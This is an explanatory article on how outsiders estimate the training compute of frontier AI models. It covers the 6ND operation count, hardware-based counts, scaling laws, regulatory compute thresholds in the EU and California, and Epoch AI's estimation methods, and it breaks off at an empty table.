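# Estimating the training compute of frontier AI models when batch size and algorithmic efficiency are uncertain

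## What training compute is and why it has to be estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the training compute of Gopher, a language model DeepMind announced in 2021, at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Forecasters use such figures to judge how fast AI is growing, and lawmakers in Europe and California have tied legal duties to them. But the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rarely publish the number, so everyone else has to estimate it from what is known about the model, its data and the chips.

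FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. They are easy to confuse, partly because some writers use "FLOPs" for the count and others use "FLOPS" for the speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At that speed, one H100 would need about 18 years to perform Gopher's operations, and a thousand would need about a week if they divided the work perfectly and never paused. Real chips fall short of their peak speed, and the fraction of it they achieve over a run is called their utilization.

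### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model has N adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine these probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

A toy model with one parameter, w, is enough to show the procedure. Suppose it can continue "the cat sat on the" with only "mat" or "rug". It gives "mat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−w) and "rug" the rest, so each gets 50% when w is zero. The training text contains the phrase four times, followed three times by "mat" and once by "rug".

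In the forward pass, the computer runs the text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Here the loss is 0.693 for every prediction. In the backward pass, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w rises. Each "mat" contributes −0.5 and the "rug" +0.5, for an average of −0.25. Because the gradient is negative, raising w would lower the loss, so the computer increases w by the size of the gradient times a chosen factor called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, w becomes 0.25, the probability of "mat" rises to 56%, and the average loss falls to 0.638.

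The cycle then repeats with the new w. If the text keeps the same proportions, w settles near 1.10, where "mat" has a probability of 75% and the loss is 0.562. Further training can't lower the loss because the text is partly unpredictable.

The four predictions between one update and the next form a batch, and each update is a step. Real runs differ mainly in scale. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their theory, has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its batch size (B) was 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million from midway on. When the batch size is constant, the number of steps (S) is D/B. With its two batch sizes, Chinchilla took somewhere between 620,000 and 700,000 steps. Each token requires a forward and a backward pass through the parameters, so training compute grows roughly with N times D.

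### Scaling laws and the 20-token rule

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and proposed this form:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and it corresponds to 0.562 in the toy example. The term with N is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on limited data. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. With α near 0.35, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the term with N.

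For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. A run is compute-optimal when its split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the formula as L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. Applied to Gopher and Chinchilla, which had nearly the same training compute, it gives these values:

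| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts its performance a little compared with Gopher, but its additional training data helps more. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in academic subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

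In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found instead that both should grow about equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which Kaplan's team had lowered on the same fixed schedule in every run, making short runs perform worse than they could have.

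In compute-optimal training, parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, so their ratio stays constant at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters needs 205 billion tokens and 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters, a hundred times as many, needs 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, about ten thousand times the compute.

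Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated the best split in three ways, and one of them, the fitted formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original lead authors confirmed. Their corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio stays nearly constant across compute budgets because α and β are nearly equal. However, the figure of 20 was measured on particular data, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which better data lowered the optimal ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two comparable runs at large scale.

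Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), while developers of later models deliberately went far past 20. A small model with a long training run takes more compute to train than a compute-optimal model of equal quality, but less to run. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at over ten times the Chinchilla amount. An estimate of its training compute based only on its parameter count and the rule would have been too low by the same factor.

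### Why more chips do not always mean a faster run

Chips can share the work within a step. In the toy example, four chips could take one sentence each, since all four gradients are computed at the same w = 0. But none of them can begin the next step until the four results have been combined to give w = 0.25. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the same pattern at full scale: many copies of the model process different parts of the batch, and the chips pool their gradients before each update. Chips can also divide up the large multiplications inside the model. But each layer of the model takes the output of the layer below as its input, so every token has to pass through the layers in order, and the gradients travel back in reverse order. Because steps and layers must run one after another, a run has a minimum duration no matter how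 many chips it uses. A larger batch lowers that minimum because it puts more work into each step and reduces the number of steps. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) notes that doubling the batch halves the number of steps only up to a point. Past the critical batch size, the extra tokens are increasingly wasted.

### Three questions behind one number

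A figure such as 10^27 FLOP can answer three quite different questions, and much confusion about compute comes from sliding between them.

The compute used in a past training run is a matter of fact that somebody at the developer could look up. Outsiders are uncertain about it only because they lack information.

The compute a future training run could use has to be estimated, since there is no record of the run yet. It depends on money, chips, electricity and the time allowed, and on how far developers can raise the batch size before the serial steps limit them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph address this question with a theoretical model because an experiment would take millions of chips.

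The compute required for a given ability depends on the training methods. Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, used the same compute but scored more than seven percentage points apart. A requirement in FLOP is therefore of little use without a date or a description of the methods. Forecasters often express later improvements as effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra operations.

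The answers constrain one another. If a training run has been completed, a run of that size is feasible, and the resulting model's abilities require at most that much compute, possibly less, given the same methods and data. Abilities can keep increasing even if the size of future runs is limited, as long as methods keep improving.

### Who needs the number, and who has it

Developers themselves need an estimate before they begin training. They can usually afford a very large run only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so they have to choose the model size and the number of tokens in advance. Afterwards, they have good reason not to disclose how much compute they used. A rival who knew the figure could estimate what the model cost and, by comparing the compute with the model's test scores, how efficient the developer's methods were. Parameter and token counts would also reveal part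 of how the model was trained.

Regulators need to know training compute because they want a simple test they can apply before anyone has measured what a model can do. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it uses training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

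The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, which still uses this figure. A compute-optimal dense model trained with that much compute would have about 280 billion parameters, the same as Gopher, but would be trained on about 20 times as many tokens as Gopher was. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

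Which compute counts toward the total is partly a legal choice, so two careful people can reach different totals for the same model. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that follows the main run. The Commission also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety evaluations and failed experiments does not count.

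Fixed thresholds also become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Act allows for changes to the threshold as algorithms or hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027 and review it every year after that.

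None of this makes the numbers public. European providers whose models cross the threshold notify the Commission, and their own estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but the report does not have to include training compute, and developers may redact anything that would expose trade secrets or weaken their cybersecurity. Officials also cannot easily check what companies tell them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying declared training runs and detecting undeclared ones.

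## Counting the operations in a training run

Outsiders can estimate training compute in two ways. The operation count multiplies the model's size by the number of training tokens, and the hardware count multiplies the chips' speed by the time they ran. The two methods use almost entirely different facts, so when a developer publishes enough information for both, anyone can check one against the other.

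### Six operations per parameter per token

Most of a language model's parameters are weights. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number from the layer below and adds the product to a running total for the layer above. The forward pass therefore takes two operations per weight per token.

The backward pass takes twice as many. By the time the computer gets back down to this weight, it knows g, the rate at which the loss changes as y rises. It multiplies g by x to get the gradient for the weight, and adds the result to a sum for the batch. It also multiplies g by w to find how the loss changes as x rises, and adds that to a sum for the layer below, which needs it to work out its own gradients. If w is 3, x is 2 and g is 0.5, the weight's gradient is 1 and the number handed down is 1.5. These two multiplications and two additions bring the total for both passes to six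 operations per parameter per token:

C = 6ND

The update at the end of each step takes a few more operations per parameter, but a step in Chinchilla's run covered at least 1.5 million tokens, so the update is a negligible share of the total.

For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 205 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' figure. For Gopher, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 12% less than their figure.

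A more careful method adds up the operations layer by layer. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's account of how it fills its database of AI models, applies this method to the original 2017 transformer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 if N includes all 213 million parameters. That is too high because about 62 million of them are entries in tables that turn tokens into numbers, which the computer only looks up. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

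### What the formula leaves out

Language models use attention to relate each token in a text to earlier ones. These comparisons multiply intermediate results by each other rather than by parameters, so 6ND leaves them out. They add roughly 12 × layers × width × text length operations per token, where width is the number of values the attention layer handles for each token. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes this term for a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. The term accounts for 12.9 billion of the 57.9 billion operations per token, or 22%. With texts 16 times as long, the comparisons would take more than four times as many operations as the calculations that use parameters. The term counts every pair of tokens, although a token attends only to earlier ones, so the number of operations needed is closer to half what the term gives.

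Developers usually avoid most of this computation by training on short texts first and long ones only near the end. Many also restrict attention in most layers to nearby tokens.

Recomputation is the other large omission. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers can delete some and recompute them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which turns 6ND into 8ND. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more selective method for one memory-intensive part of the model, which recomputes the results that need little computation and stores those that need more. Whether repeated operations count as training compute depends on the purpose of the estimate, because they use chip time without adding to what the model learns.

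### Why sparse models count by active parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts are not used for that token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model of this kind, has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It takes about as much compute per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, but the hardware has to hold all 47 billion in memory.

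The distinction between total and active parameters matters more as sparsity, the ratio of total to active, rises. Sparsity is under 4 for Mixtral and about 33 for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. Using the total for DeepSeek-V4 would overstate its training compute about 33-fold.

Sparse models tend to use chips less efficiently than dense models. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), models with 32 experts needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as dense models of the same active size trained on the same number of tokens. Average utilization was 22.0% for the sparse models and 35.7% for the dense ones. The operation count is the same for both, so the difference affects only the hardware count, which accounts for it correctly only if the estimator knows the right utilization.

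### The hardware count

The second method uses this formula:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Epoch AI uses iGPT-L, an image model OpenAI announced in 2020, to show how to estimate training compute from chip time. OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips ran at 30% utilization, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

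Utilization is the weak point because developers often don't publish it. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%, and prefers counting operations when both methods are possible. Published figures also need care because the usual measure, model FLOP utilization, leaves out recomputation, while hardware FLOP utilization includes it. Neither accounts for time when a run is stopped, or for steps lost when it crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) therefore also multiplies by goodput, the fraction of time that goes into lasting progress.

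### Both counts for one model

Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) from the company Reflection, is a good test because *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives every number that both methods need. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The token count includes repeats, and an estimate based on only the 13.7 trillion unique tokens would be 42% too low.

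The operation count is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

For the hardware count, Reflection uses a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, the whole cluster could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 21.9 days. Utilization was 21% when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18% because the chips needed more than half an hour to get back up to speed after each of the 103 restarts. Goodput was 77%. Multiplying the cluster's maximum by 18% and 77% gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

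| Method | FLOP | Relative to operation count |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 |
| Hardware count, 18% utilization and 77% goodput | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Hardware count, 21% utilization, no allowance for lost time | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| Hardware count, 40% utilization assumed | 1.05 × 10^25 | 3.1 |

The first two rows differ by about 8%. Neither includes attention, which was only about 2% of the operations because five of every six layers limit it to 512 tokens. Recomputation can't explain the difference either, because Reflection didn't use it in pre-training. The most likely cause is how Reflection accounted for the 1.7 of the 21.9 days when the cluster did other work. If the 77% describes only the remaining 20.2 days, the hardware count falls to 3.3 × 10^24 and the difference disappears, although Reflection's table gives the figure for the full period. Rounding could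 also explain some of the difference, since an average utilization of 17.5% would lower the count by 3%.

The last row is an estimate an outsider might have made knowing only the number of chips and days, and assuming a utilization from the middle of Epoch AI's range. It is three times too high and would put Beam's pre-training above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Hardware utilization was also low for Arcee's Trinity Large. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Decoder, citing Arcee, reported that training took 33 days on 2,048 B300 chips. Assuming the same peak speed per chip as for Beam, the chips averaged only about 10% of their maximum over that period. Both models are very sparse and were trained on new hardware,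 so the lower figures may not carry over to other runs, but they do suggest that 30–50% is no longer a safe default.

### 16-bit and 8-bit speeds

Chips calculate faster with numbers that take up fewer bits. Reflection trained Beam mostly in BF16, a 16-bit format, so the 16-bit peak was the right one to use. Other developers train partly in 8-bit formats (FP8), where Nvidia's chips have a considerably higher peak. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and 1,513 trillion when the developer says it trained in FP8.

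A utilization figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which peak speed it is a percentage of. With these two speeds, 30% of the 16-bit peak equals 20% of the 8-bit peak. An estimator who takes the 30% from one source and multiplies it by the 8-bit peak from another will overstate training compute by half. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, and notes that "utilization" defined this way can exceed 100%.

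Manufacturers' specifications can also overstate the speed available for training. Nvidia advertises 360 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, but that speed depends on a feature for skipping zeros, which is unrelated to mixtures of experts. Ordinary training can reach at most half that speed, or 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

The operation count doesn't depend on numerical precision, because a multiplication counts as one operation in any format. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for precision in its database. The drawback is that 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic can take much less chip time and money than the same number in 16-bit arithmetic.

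### What the total covers

Everything so far concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train on smaller amounts of more specialised text. For Beam this stage, called mid-training, had 950 billion tokens and adds about 4% by the operation count. Utilization fell to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of 512,000, so a hardware count needs a separate figure for each stage. (Part of that drop is an artefact: Reflection leaves attention out of its utilization figures, and long texts need more of it.)

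The operations in reinforcement learning are harder to count. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2N operations, and training on it takes the usual 6N. Some methods also use another 2N to run a frozen reference copy of the model on the same text, which helps keep the new version from drifting too far from the original. The total is therefore 8N operations per token, or 10N with a reference model.

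This simple count misses some of the work in real runs. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) adds a separate item for the models that grade the attempts. Beam also had to process text it hadn't generated, such as the output of programs it had run, and for much of the run it processed more new input tokens than it generated. Reflection also discarded attempts that took too long, so some of the generated text never reached the training stage.

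Generating synthetic data also takes 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters in the model that writes it. Sirovatka and colleagues report over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large. If the writing model had 10 billion active parameters, generating them would have taken 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 12% of the pre-training compute. With 100 billion, it would have taken more than the pre-training. Several models can share one synthetic dataset, so the estimator has to decide how to divide the compute among them. *It's All Training* (2026) spreads the GPU-hours for a synthetic corpus over the four models trained on it, but it leaves out 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that helped prepare the data, since those ran on Google's chips.

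Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's output, raises a similar problem. Reflection trained two specialised versions of Beam, one for tasks such as programming and one for conversation and safety, and then trained a single model to imitate both. Each token of that last stage needed a forward pass through a teacher as well as the student's own training. The large reinforcement learning run trained only the programming teacher. Counting only the released model's training would be misleading because it would omit that run, which is the source of much of the model's skill.

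Databases differ in what they count as training compute. Epoch AI's total includes the compute used to train any pre-trained model that the developer started from, but fine-tuning compute is recorded in a separate column.

### The share of reinforcement learning

Recent figures for reinforcement learning's share of compute range from about 1% to perhaps most of the total. *EngGPT2* (2026) is near the low end, reporting that all training after the main stages took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours and 0.6% of the total 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 763 of about 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, which exclude the original pre-training of the model that the developers built on.

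At the other extreme, Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or 294,000 GPU-days, compared with 135,000 for pre-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls this one of the largest such runs by any open lab, and performance was still improving when the run ended.

The reinforcement learning run took more than twice the chip time of pre-training but did not necessarily use more than twice the operations, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. At the run's largest configured scale, 8,576 chips generated text and 1,920 did the training. Reflection doesn't report utilization for this stage. If it averaged 6%, the run used as many FLOP as pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning on H800s in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. For Beam, a utilization between 1% and 20% would put the run's compute between a sixth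 of the pre-training compute and more than three times as much. Beam's total could therefore fall on either side of 10^25 FLOP, even though its pre-training compute is known to within about 10%.

Studies of the best split don't settle how reinforcement learning's share of training compute will change. With a tiny model of 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A weak model rarely finds a correct answer, so early on it gains more from further pre-training. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), however, the best share rises with the budget and then falls, and pre-training always gets the largest part. Neither setting is much like a frontier model that works on software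 tasks for hours. Beam is better evidence of how developers now split compute, though it is a single case and its split may not be optimal.

### Final runs and research spending

Most counts leave out failed runs and experiments. Before training Beam, Reflection tested every proposed change on a series of smaller models, and the figures above don't include the compute for those tests. Smaller projects give some idea of how much compute such counts omit. The experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026) took about 34,000 GPU-hours, while the whole project took about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. The synthetic corpus in *It's All Training* took 16,044 GPU-hours, of which 6,145 were used to produce the final version and the rest for exploratory development.

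For large companies the best evidence comes from stock market filings. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research and development (R&D) compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind the models that each company released, including post-training. They took the FLOP of each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into GPU-hours and then dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Because companies pay for compute before a model comes out, they matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. They added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI:

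| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |

These companies spent roughly three to nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar they spent on final training runs. Treating a company's research budget as the cost of one training run would therefore overestimate that cost several times over.

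The individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, though that is a lower bound because the research spending on those models is still counted. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only compute services bought from other companies, not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower.

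Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what already works, which would leave more of their budget for final runs. MiniMax fits that idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. These shares are of spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

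## Estimates for frontier models whose details are secret

Reflection published every number needed to calculate Beam's training compute in two ways. The developers of the most capable models publish far less, so outsiders work from fragments such as a leaked chip count, an executive's remark about cost, or the power capacity of a company's data centres. Most of the resulting estimates are based on hardware, with guesses for the missing inputs.

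The training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is fairly simple to estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of about 300 trillion FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilization of 30–50% reduces that to between 1.8 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to utilization of about a third.

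Remarks about cost give looser estimates. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates based on comparisons with other models carry over any error in the other model's estimate. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI raised this figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection had reported that much for an earlier, weaker model.

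### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed that the total power capacity of the data centres it uses tripled during 2024, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) to 0.6 GW, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert these figures into a number of chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Each chip is counted according to its peak 8-bit speed relative to the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s.

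An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and other computing equipment adds an estimated 14%, for a total of about 1,450 watts. If all 1.9 GW had gone to H100s, OpenAI would have had 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast, so an all-GB200 fleet would have equalled 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before. That gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

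Part of the uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by power. Epoch AI thinks the figures most likely cover only the computing equipment, but allows a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other overhead, which would mean fewer chips. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. Its agreement with the power-based estimate is reassuring, although the two methods differ by about 30% for the end of 2024.

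The evidence is weaker for other companies. The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are uncertain mainly because their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 46%, but it could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

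Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

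At 40% of peak speed, OpenAI's entire stock of chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. No real run would have come close, because OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and needed much of the rest for experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had begun the year with about 500,000, and he said it "would be pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of them for three months.

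### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

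Suppose that the fitted curve for a benchmark is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−2(log₁₀C − 25)))

The curve passes 50% at 10^25 FLOP. A score of 73% implies 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 75% implies 3.5 × 10^25. Near the top, the curve flattens, so the estimate becomes very sensitive to the score. A score of 95% implies 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, while 97% implies 5.5 × 10^26, nearly twice as much.

Epoch AI tested the method by withholding models of known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method put at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24. One would expect an overestimate like this for a model trained with unusually efficient methods, since it would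 score like a model trained with more compute.

Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before they answer, because their scores may have a different relationship to training compute. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others, and better methods would probably have made its compute estimate too high.

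It is circular to use compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study how ability depends on compute. Suppose a developer finds methods that halve the compute needed for any given score, and trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. The model scores as well as an older one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its estimated compute is also 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who plots score against estimated compute will find the new model on the old curve and conclude that methods haven't improved. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these estimates from analyses of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

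### Threefold, tenfold and thirty-one-fold

Epoch AI gives entries in its database one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | The developer reported everything, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | ±10× | Another important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | ±31× | Run length and hardware are themselves guesses |

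The widths are half an order of magnitude, one order, and one and a half orders. Epoch AI chooses the label by judging which parts of an estimate are uncertain and by how much, so the widths are rounded categories rather than the output of a statistical model.

If utilization is the only unknown and lies between 30% and 50%, a wrong guess changes the result by a factor of 1.7 at most, well within the ±3× band. The error can be larger, as with Beam, where assuming 40% would have given 3.1 times the actual operation count. The example for the middle band is MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100 for a week. Its developers didn't report the numerical format or whether they used the chip's specialised units for matrix multiplication, and those details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

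Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because the model's run length and hardware come from secondhand reports. Taken literally, the error band for that label would put GPT-4's training compute between 6.8 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a much wider range than the leaked chip and day counts suggest. One reason may be that the label describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain, so it can overstate the doubt about compute alone.

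### Nesov's estimate for 2026

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, estimates that developers could pre-train the largest models of 2026 with about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of these models. The figure doesn't depend on any disclosure about a particular run. It starts from the 1–2 GW that each leading company had at the end of 2025, and assumes that 300 megawatts of it went to one pre-training run. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, each with an 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. With 40% utilization for three months, or 7.9 million seconds, the hardware count is:

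200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 = 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any of them halves the result. What differs is how far off each one could be. The ranges below are rough judgements, and each row changes one input while holding the others at Nesov's values:

| Input | Nesov's value | Plausible range | Resulting FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
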